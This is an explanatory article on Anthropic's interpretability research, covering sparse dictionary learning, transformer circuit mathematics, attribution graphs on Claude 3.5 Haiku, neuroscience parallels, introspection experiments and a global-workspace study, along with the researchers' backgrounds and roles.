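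Training such a dictionary would take an enormous amount of compute. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the amount of data must grow in proportion to N. The compute for each training step also grows with N, so the total grows as N². Going from 12 million working features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

Templeton and colleagues think that finding every feature with their method would take more computation than training Sonnet did, and that the field needs much more efficient algorithms. More computers also wouldn't help them check whether a dictionary is correct, or deal with features spread over several layers. The 2023 advertisement was right that engineering problems were holding the team back, but too optimistic about how much engineering could solve.

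### Who led the work in 2024?

The author lists show that the balance of work shifted toward engineering. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues named five core contributors, three of whom (Bricken, Batson and Jermyn) came from other sciences. Of the 26 authors in 2024, only Templeton and Conerly shared first authorship, and most of the tasks credited to them were engineering.

The division by background was clearest in who led the paper's main sections. People with doctorates in physics, astronomy or mathematics led all five sections about what the features meant. Jermyn led the two on assessing and surveying features, Batson led the two on finding features and on their role in computation, and Henighan led the one on safety. Conerly, who does not have a doctorate in any of those fields, led the section on training the autoencoders.

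Scientists and engineers still did each other's kind of work. Lindsey built the interface for steering the model and led the experiments that used it. Emmanuel Ameisen, a research engineer, and Batson designed a test of multi-step reasoning in which Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton organised a clean-up of the team's code, and nine other people joined in, including Bricken and Lindsey.

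Bricken also proposed one of the larger improvements to the algorithm. In 2023 the team had kept every feature direction at length 1. He suggested letting the lengths vary and penalising each strength multiplied by the length of its direction:

λ Σ_i f_i |d_i|

If a strength halves and its direction doubles in length, their product stays the same, so the autoencoder gains nothing from the change. Bricken first tried the idea on a related problem, and Conerly and Templeton then confirmed that it helped here.

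Conerly's most scientific contribution was to argue for training the same standard set of autoencoders at regular intervals. The team could then compare each experiment with these controls and catch changes that had accidentally made results worse, which is much the same reason laboratory scientists run controls regularly.

Above the section leads, Henighan led the dictionary-learning project, Carter managed the whole interpretability team and Olah gave general research guidance, as in 2023. Anthropic paired its technical leads with managers, who handled people's careers, recruitment, and routines such as research reviews, reading groups and code reviews.

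Each of Anthropic's subteams needed both engineers and scientists, so the company did not separate them by subteam. A job posting for engineers, republished by The Rundown AI, listed among the desirable skills the ability to design a code base in which anyone could quickly write an experiment, run it and analyse the results without running into bugs.

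## What did each background contribute to tracing circuits?

Dictionary learning finds a model's features but does not show how the model combines them to reach an answer. Anthropic's team tried to work this out in two main projects. In 2021 it analyzed very small models with linear algebra, and in 2025 it traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Physicists led neither project, though they contributed ideas and infrastructure to the first. A neuroscientist and a mathematician were among the leaders of the second, although most of the mathematics involved is standard undergraduate material.

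### A transformer as a sum of paths

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list along the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers, which contain the neurons discussed so far, process each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with both attention and an MLP.

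The simplest possible model has no layers at all. It looks up the numbers for the present token, t, and converts them directly into scores for the next one:

scores = W_U W_E t

W_E is the grid of weights that looks up tokens, and W_U is the one that produces the scores. A model with only these two grids can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. With two layers, the calculation becomes

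scores = W_U (1 + all heads in layer 2)(1 + all heads in layer 1) W_E t

Multiplying out the brackets turns this product into a sum. If each layer has 12 heads, the sum has one direct path from the input to the output, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer. Every path starts at a token in the text and ends at the scores for the next token, so researchers can examine each path separately and add up the results.

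Each head does two jobs, which the researchers also separated. Its output at the present token is

Σ_j A_j W_OV x_j

Here x_j is the list of numbers at token j, and A_j is the share of the head's attention that goes to that token. The QK circuit sets the shares by comparing the present token with each earlier one, and so determines where the head gets its information. The OV circuit, W_OV, determines what the head copies from there. If researchers record the shares on one run and hold them fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, so the contributions of different tokens add up. The team used this method again in 2025.

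For a model with one layer, Elhage and colleagues could write the QK and OV circuits as tables that relate every token to every other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. They found some odd behaviour by looking at the largest entries. A head that makes the model more likely to write "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make it more likely to write "keep … in bay". The QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but nothing in the head relates "in" to "mind".

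The team used eigenvalues to summarise these large tables. A positive eigenvalue in an OV table means some mixture of tokens raises its own scores, which is a sign of copying. A random table would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied. The test is good evidence of copying but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues even when some tokens lower their own scores.

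### The induction head

A model with one layer copies rather crudely. In the string "Aunt Sally met Aunt", the most likely next word is "Sally", because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier. A head in a one-layer model can compare "Sally" with the present token, but whether it copies "Sally" can't depend on the word that came before it. A second layer lets the model use that earlier word too.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
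|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Aunt | Sally | met | Aunt |
| Copied in by a head in layer 1 | – | Aunt | Sally | met |

A head in the first layer copies each token one place to the right, so position 2 holds "Sally" together with a record that "Aunt" came before it. At position 4, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, compares the current token, "Aunt", with the first head's records. It finds a match at position 2 and copies the token from there, which raises the score for "Sally".

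Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, so they did not depend on which words usually go together. If the explanation is right, an induction head's QK circuit should also match identical tokens, and its OV circuit should copy them. Both circuits had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head the team found.

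One of the paper's diagrams misstated how strongly the heads in the two layers were connected, because the team's software had changed the order in which it multiplied some matrices to save time. Reordering a product leaves its eigenvalues essentially unchanged, but it can change the product's overall size, which the diagram was supposed to show. For example, AB can be zero when BA is not. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic explanation was still correct, but the model was more complicated than the team had thought.

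Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that most of their mathematics was not new. Another group had already derived the same sum of paths while studying what transformers can compute. The Anthropic team's contribution was to use this mathematics to find out what particular heads do.

According to the contribution statement in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the framework came out of a year of conversations between Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, and their contributions can't be fully separated. The statement lists some examples of who did what. Olah, who has no university degree, developed the basic ideas, discovered induction heads and drafted the article. Nanda, who studied mathematics at Cambridge, greatly improved the team's understanding of how heads combine, and analysed the small models with Olah. Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and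 heads. Elhage trained the small models and built Garcon, the software that gave researchers access to a model's activations.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, all physicists by training, contributed "especially important insights", which the statement doesn't describe. Tom Henighan, another physicist, worked on the training infrastructure and helped manage the computing cluster. The only specific tasks on record for most of the physicists are engineering and management, though they may have influenced the theory a good deal in conversation.

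### Replacing the neurons with features

The 2021 method could not handle MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a normal transformer's weights. Superposition made the neurons in those layers too hard to interpret, and the team had no good substitute for them until dictionary learning worked. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) combined sparse features with the earlier technique of holding attention fixed. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

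They began by training a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

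ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} f_k

Here f_k lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} contains the directions they write to layer ℓ. A feature's strength is zero unless its input exceeds a threshold.

Training minimises the squared error in these predictions plus a penalty on activity:

λ Σ_i tanh(c |d_i| f_i)

Here |d_i| is the length of everything feature i writes, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off as its input grows. It is 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and nearly 1 at 4. Making an already strong feature stronger therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas the simple penalty in the 2023 autoencoders kept pushing every feature's strength down.

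Circuits are shorter when each feature can write to several layers, as in a cross-layer transcoder. A transformer often strengthens the same information at one layer after another. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. In a comparison on a single prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

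This simplification can hide steps in the computation. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. If the real model does the same, the shorter circuit, though easier to read, misdescribes how the model works.

The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token. The one for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active. When the researchers replaced the research model's MLP layers with the 10-million-feature transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. Leaving out the easiest tokens lowered that figure, but errors at one layer also feed into the next, so a transcoder on its own is a poor copy of the model.

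A well-funded academic group can afford to train a cross-layer transcoder, at least on a small model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing time for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight model would take about 3,844 hours, or two and a half days on 64 GPUs. Cross-layer transcoders also send far more data between chips than per-layer ones do, so engineers have to spend more time on networking.

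### From features to an attribution graph

To study a prompt, the researchers correct the substitute model so that its output exactly matches the real model's. They run the real model on the prompt and record its attention shares and the scaling factors it uses to normalise the residual stream. They hold these fixed, then add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real activations.

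Features now affect one another in a very simple way. The influence of feature s on feature t is

f_s × w_{s→t}

The weight w_{s→t} measures how much of what s writes ends up in what t reads, whether it goes straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. If three features have strengths of 2, 1 and 4, and weights to t of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, they contribute 1.0, −0.3 and 0.4, so the input to t is 1.1. If attention could also change, these contributions would no longer sum to the input, because changing one feature might alter how much information the others pass on.

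The attribution graph maps all these influences. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the team prunes it.

For pruning, the researchers ignore the sign of each influence and rescale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. The table of these rescaled influences is A. They then calculate

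B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I = A + A² + A³ + …

I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it changes nothing. A contains the direct influence of each node on every other, A² the influence along all two-step paths, A³ along all three-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its steps. B adds up the influence along every path from one node to another.

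For example, suppose an output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 directly from a token, and the feature gets half its input from the token and half from an error term. The feature's influence on the output is 0.7. The token's influence is 0.3 directly plus 0.7 × 0.5 through the feature, or 0.65, although its direct share is less than half the feature's. The error term's influence is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35.

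By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the connections that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and leaves one connection in 500. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable.

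A mathematician would recognise the formula as a Neumann series, but using it does not require an unusual background. Economists use the same sum to calculate how much steel goes into a car, including the steel in the machines that made its parts. The rest of the method also built on work outside Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues say the logic of their graphs is essentially the same as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, who had already used per-layer transcoders to trace individual prompts.

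A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many of them nearly duplicates, so researchers group related features by hand. In one prompt, where the model was forming an acronym, three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit. They also tried grouping features automatically, but no method worked well enough.

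Grouping by hand is subjective, but the features are often too specific to use on their own. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

### Testing a graph on the real model

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Researchers test it by changing some features inside the real model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

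Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly. That is a good result, but the test is easier than it sounds because the researchers held attention fixed during the experiment as well, which makes some direct effects almost certain to match the graph. The test is mainly informative about effects that pass through other features.

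A broader test gave weaker results. The team disturbed the substitute and the real research model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Agreement fell further at later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. An attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy over a few steps than over a long chain of them.

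### How Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Batson and colleagues, applies the method to Haiku. Its simplest case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could be reasoning in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised the association between the two cities.

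The graph showed two paths to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate a group of features that makes the model output "Austin". The other was a weaker set of connections that ran directly from the Dallas features to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the real model, Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku gave the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

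The researchers' best test was to change the middle step, the state. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then they returned to the original prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that result, so the model must have used the state to find the capital, at least in part.

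Lindsey, Batson and colleagues compare the combination of direct and indirect paths to a "coherent feedforward loop", a pattern that often occurs in biological systems. The comparison gives the pattern a name and may help readers from biology. The evidence for the pattern comes from the graph and the experiments, and doesn't depend on the biological term.

Arithmetic was a more mathematical case, because the team could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Some features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the two sets gave 95. When the team suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features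 for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also explained why the model needs the intermediate features, in what is probably the clearest mathematical reasoning in either paper. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. If a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two sums would both be positive. The same four contributions make up its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those inputs would also be positive, even though neither pair adds up to 5. A single feature therefore can't respond, in one step, to every pair that adds up to 5 and to nothing else.

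### Where the method fails

These were among the successes, as the team found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. A researcher could spend more than an hour on one graph, and the team had not extended the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. Each graph also explains only one output token, but a model often reasons over several paragraphs.

Holding attention fixed is also a serious limitation. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. The 2021 method could explain this, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method is a step backwards here. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it determined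 that B was correct.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's behavior. When someone asks Haiku which sport the invented person Michael Batkin plays, it declines to answer. Lindsey, Batson and colleagues found that features for "can't answer" are on by default, and that features for a known person or a known answer suppress them. They discovered this by comparing the prompt with one about Michael Jordan. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku made up an answer.

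The same case produced one of the few experiments that contradicted a graph. Activating the features for unknown names should have made Haiku refuse to answer questions about Jordan, but it did not. The experiments also required very large changes to the features, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

### Who led the work in 2025?

The two papers have the same 27 authors. The contribution statement in *Circuit Tracing* has separate categories for method development, infrastructure and tools, the interactive interface, case studies, writing, and support and leadership. This division of work is more formal than in 2021, when a few people worked on everything from theory to software.

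Eight people were core or lead contributors to both papers: Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Turner, Brian Chen, Craig Citro and Joshua Batson. Lindsey, the neuroscientist, was the only lead contributor to the "Biology" paper. Batson, the mathematician, was the corresponding author of both. Ameisen, an engineer, is listed first on the methods paper. Henighan and Adam Jermyn, the physicists profiled earlier, are authors but not core contributors, and Kaplan is not an author of either paper.

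Lindsey, a neuroscientist, was therefore most prominent in the part of the research that most resembles experimental biology. His training may well have influenced which experiments the team ran and how it described them. The researchers compare their graphs to a "wiring diagram" of the brain, and they thank the theoretical neuroscientists Larry Abbott, Shaul Druckmann and Ashok Litwin-Kumar, among others, for comments on a draft. But the central steps of the method, including transcoders, frozen attention and per-prompt graphs, came from machine learning.

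In May 2025 Anthropic released software that let people outside the team make attribution graphs of open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with the research group Decode, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

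### Connections that do nothing

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Researchers would prefer a map of the connections that hold for every prompt, and a transcoder seems to provide one. The fixed part of the connection between two features, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, is

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}) · e_t

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the direction that feature s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that feature t reads. The sum covers the layers between the two features. The weight is large when the two directions line up.

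Superposition adds many meaningless connections to this map. For example, when five features are stored as a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81, so every feature is connected to every other, even if they are unrelated. The same thing happens among millions of features that share a residual stream. In the research model, many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

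One way to remove them is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active feature s is when feature t is active:

V_st × E[f_s f_t] / E[f_t]

E is the average over a large amount of text. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. For a feature that makes the research model name a game, the formula removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to ultimate frisbee. But it also deletes the strongest inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time. This loss matters because suppression determined whether Haiku could answer a question.

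In July 2025 Olah, Turner and Tom Conerly returned to the problem in a short note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. As in the 2022 superposition research, they worked with an artificial system, where researchers know which features should be connected and can recognise the other connections as interference. Physicists often simplify problems this way, but by then the whole team did too, and none of these three is among the physicists profiled earlier.

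### Counting characters in a line

In October 2025 Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, including Olah and Batson, published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. It receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break and compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

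The count lies along a curve that bends through several dimensions of the residual stream. A family of features covers the curve, each active over a limited range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

The geometry of these features explains how the model uses its count, while a list of them would show only that it keeps one. Attention heads twist the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is near. This lets the model estimate the remaining space. The model represents that space and the length of the next word in directions nearly at right angles, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. For example, if a line is 80 characters wide and the model has used 74, a word that needs 8 characters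 falls on the side for words that don't fit, and the model starts a new line.

The researchers tested this explanation by altering the model's internal count. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the count, and they compare these strings to visual illusions. Mathematics and neuroscience both appear to have been more useful here than in most of the earlier circuits work. The geometry is part of the explanation, because researchers could not describe how the model compares two lengths without it. The comparison with place cells is looser, but the team did measure a set of units that each respond to one range of a continuous quantity.

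## Which experimental methods and theories came from neuroscience?

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers run many of the same kinds of experiments. Most of these methods probably reached interpretability through machine learning, or are simple enough that people in either field could have thought of them. The idea that most clearly came from neuroscience is a theory of consciousness, which Anthropic's researchers used in 2026 to decide what to look for in Claude.

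### Four kinds of experiment

| Kind of experiment | In a brain | In a model | Likely source for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Tuning curves of cells | Activations of neurons or features | Shared, with some terms from neuroscience |
| Removal | Lesions, silencing cells with light | Ablation | Machine learning, which took the word from biology |
| Stimulation | Electrodes, activating cells with light | Steering | Machine learning |
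| Population analysis | Patterns across many cells | Geometry of activations | Shared |

A tuning curve shows how the strength of a cell's response varies with one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. The character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also have tuning curves. The term comes from neuroscience, but looking for the inputs that most activate a unit would be obvious in any field.

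Recording from neurons is much easier in a model than in a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah points out that a neuroscientist's readings are noisy, that cells change or die, and that no two animals have the same neurons. But every copy of the image classifier InceptionV1 has the same car-detecting neuron, so researchers at different institutions can build on one another's findings. They also know the strength of every connection, which a wiring diagram of a brain would not reveal. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones, because the network reuses the same weights across the image.

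Feature visualisation went the other way, from the study of artificial networks to neuroscience. Researchers start with random noise and adjust the image until an artificial neuron fires strongly. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron must respond to more than an ear or a patch of fur. Neuroscientists have tried training an artificial network to imitate a biological neuron, then optimising images for the imitation. Olah doubts that this works as well, because parts of the image might excite the imitation but not the biological neuron.

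Neuroscientists learn what part of a brain does by studying damage to it, called a lesion, or by temporarily silencing cells with optogenetics, which uses light to control them. In machine learning, an ablation study usually means removing part of a system to see how much its performance suffers. Interpretability researchers use ablation to learn what a part does, which is closer to a lesion study. Olah mentions researchers who removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons, and others who made a game-playing program blind to one enemy without harming its other skills.

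Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations. It serves the same purpose as stimulating a brain, but an electrode excites whichever cells are near its tip, while steering adds a chosen pattern across all the neurons. It most closely resembles earlier work in language technology, where researchers found that subtracting the list of numbers representing "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to "queen".

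Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have long studied codes spread across many units, often with similar tools. For instance, machine-learning researchers can compare two layers of a model by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. Neuroscientists compare brain areas in much the same way.

### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

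Researchers who can easily record from a system and edit it exactly may still not understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviour". Eric Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that people understand this chip at every level, unlike anything in biology. They could therefore check whether the methods gave the right answer.

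*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. The methods included looking for transistors with tuning curves, removing transistors one at a time and searching for overall patterns in the activity. They found some structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information. For example, removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong and left the other two games running. Each transistor is only a switch, and Donkey Kong happened to depend on an operation that the other games did not use. A neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that the cells were specialised for Donkey Kong. A useful explanation of the chip would describe larger parts, such as the circuit that adds numbers and the registers that store them.

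Interpretability researchers have full access to a model and can change it exactly, but these advantages are not enough, because Jonas and Kording had them too with their simulated chip.

A better reply is that researchers can choose more suitable parts to study than single neurons. Superposition makes single neurons a poor level for explaining a language model, as single transistors are for a chip, and dictionary learning offers better candidates. Researchers can also predict the specific effect of a change, not only that something will break, as Anthropic's team did when it swapped Haiku's internal representation of Texas for that of California. The equivalent for the chip would be to change the number in a register and correctly predict the new score on the screen, which requires knowing what the register is for.

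Even this reply has limits, because nobody has a language model's design to check the explanation against. Engineers built the chip from modules, but the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules describes it at all. Nobody knows this about language models either. Most of Anthropic's attribution graphs were unsatisfying, perhaps because the method needs improvement, or perhaps because much of what the model does doesn't divide into neat parts.

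### Asking a model about its own activations

A language model can also answer questions about what researchers do to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, October 2025) tested whether Claude models detect when someone adds a concept to their activations.

Jack Lindsey first computed a direction for each of 50 words. For "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for 100 other words. Next, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he added one word's direction to the residual stream during the question and the answer.

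At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. To count as a success, it had to say that it had noticed something before it named the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials.

Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. The injection might make the model more likely to say yes, so he repeated it with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to notice a thought because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. He therefore instructed it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the model still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

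The lack of false positives is more convincing than the 20 per cent figure. Lindsey tried several layers and strengths, with 50 trials for each combination, and picked the best setting, so the true success rate could be noticeably lower. Later research supports the basic finding. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found no false positives, and the ability was strongest when models acted as the assistants they had been trained to be. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models, which could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably say what. This suggests a general ability to detect unusual activations, a possibility Lindsey had also considered, more than an ability to inspect particular thoughts.

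In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injected thoughts to the model. He asked it which word came to mind when it read a sentence, forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the answer was an accident, but it was more likely to say it was intentional if he had added the "bread" direction to its activations while it read the sentence. Adding the direction after the forced answer did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to check what it was representing earlier, not only whether the word fits the text. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the model's layers, whereas the model detected injected thoughts best two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

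The study resembles work by neurosurgeons, who have long stimulated the brains of awake patients and asked what they felt. Lindsey trained as a neuroscientist and is the paper's only author, so his background may have helped, but he presents the injection method as an application of activation steering. In his acknowledgments, he also credits Joshua Batson, the mathematician, and two other colleagues with suggesting important control experiments, and Tom Henighan, the physicist, and Craig Citro with supporting the software infrastructure.

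### A theory of consciousness as a source of experiments

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a small shared workspace, where many processes can use it. The person can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory that specifies which kinds of neuron might form the workspace.

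In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar arrangement in Claude. Anthropic says in its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that the theory inspired the experiments. Wes Gurnee and Lindsey came up with the main method and the connection to conscious access. Lindsey and Nicholas Sofroniew proposed experiments based on the theory, and Lindsey supervised the project. The other 13 authors include Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen, who gave regular feedback.

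The researchers began with reportability, looking for activations that a model could put into words if someone asked. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

scores = W_U J_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and h_final is the residual stream at the end of the model, for the same token or a later one. J_ℓ is a table of how much each number in h_final changes, on average, when each number in h_ℓ changes slightly. W_U converts the result into scores for words. A high score means the activation tends to make the model output that word, immediately or later. The researchers averaged over 1,000 passages because the effect in any one passage depends on what the model is doing there.

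None of this calculation comes from neuroscience. It improves on the logit lens, a machine-learning method that leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly to the middle layers.

The lens gives one direction for each word or piece of a word. The researchers call the sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's output, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. The more interesting question is whether they have the other properties of a workspace.

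One such property is use in reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the word "spider" appears in its J-space before it answers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered "6". Swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials on 50 similar prompts.

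Information in a workspace should also be available for many tasks. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. But across 16 kinds of question, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

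The most informative results are about tasks that do not use the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

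An experiment on line length had a similar result. When the model was only breaking lines in the right place, no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

These experiments are the best evidence that global workspace theory was useful. Other machine-learning researchers had already used the logit lens to find an intermediate step in a model's reasoning and change it. According to the theory, practised, automatic processes do not need the workspace, which gave Anthropic's team a reason to look for tasks where changing an intermediate step would have no effect.

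### What the neuroscientists thought

Anthropic invited outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache (2026), to comment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, though they have an interest in it because it supports their own theory. More usefully, they point out that the early draft did not demonstrate ignition, the sudden jump in brain activity when a person becomes aware of a stimulus. They suggest presenting stimuli at different strengths to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly.

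The published paper includes a test along these lines. The researchers mixed the input numbers for two country names in different proportions and placed the result in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activations roughly followed the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other, even when the mixture was nearly equal. The researchers were revising the paper at the time, partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, so neuroscientists outside the company probably influenced which experiments it contains.

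They also thought 25 active directions was a lot, given that people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Later analyses brought the two figures closer. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

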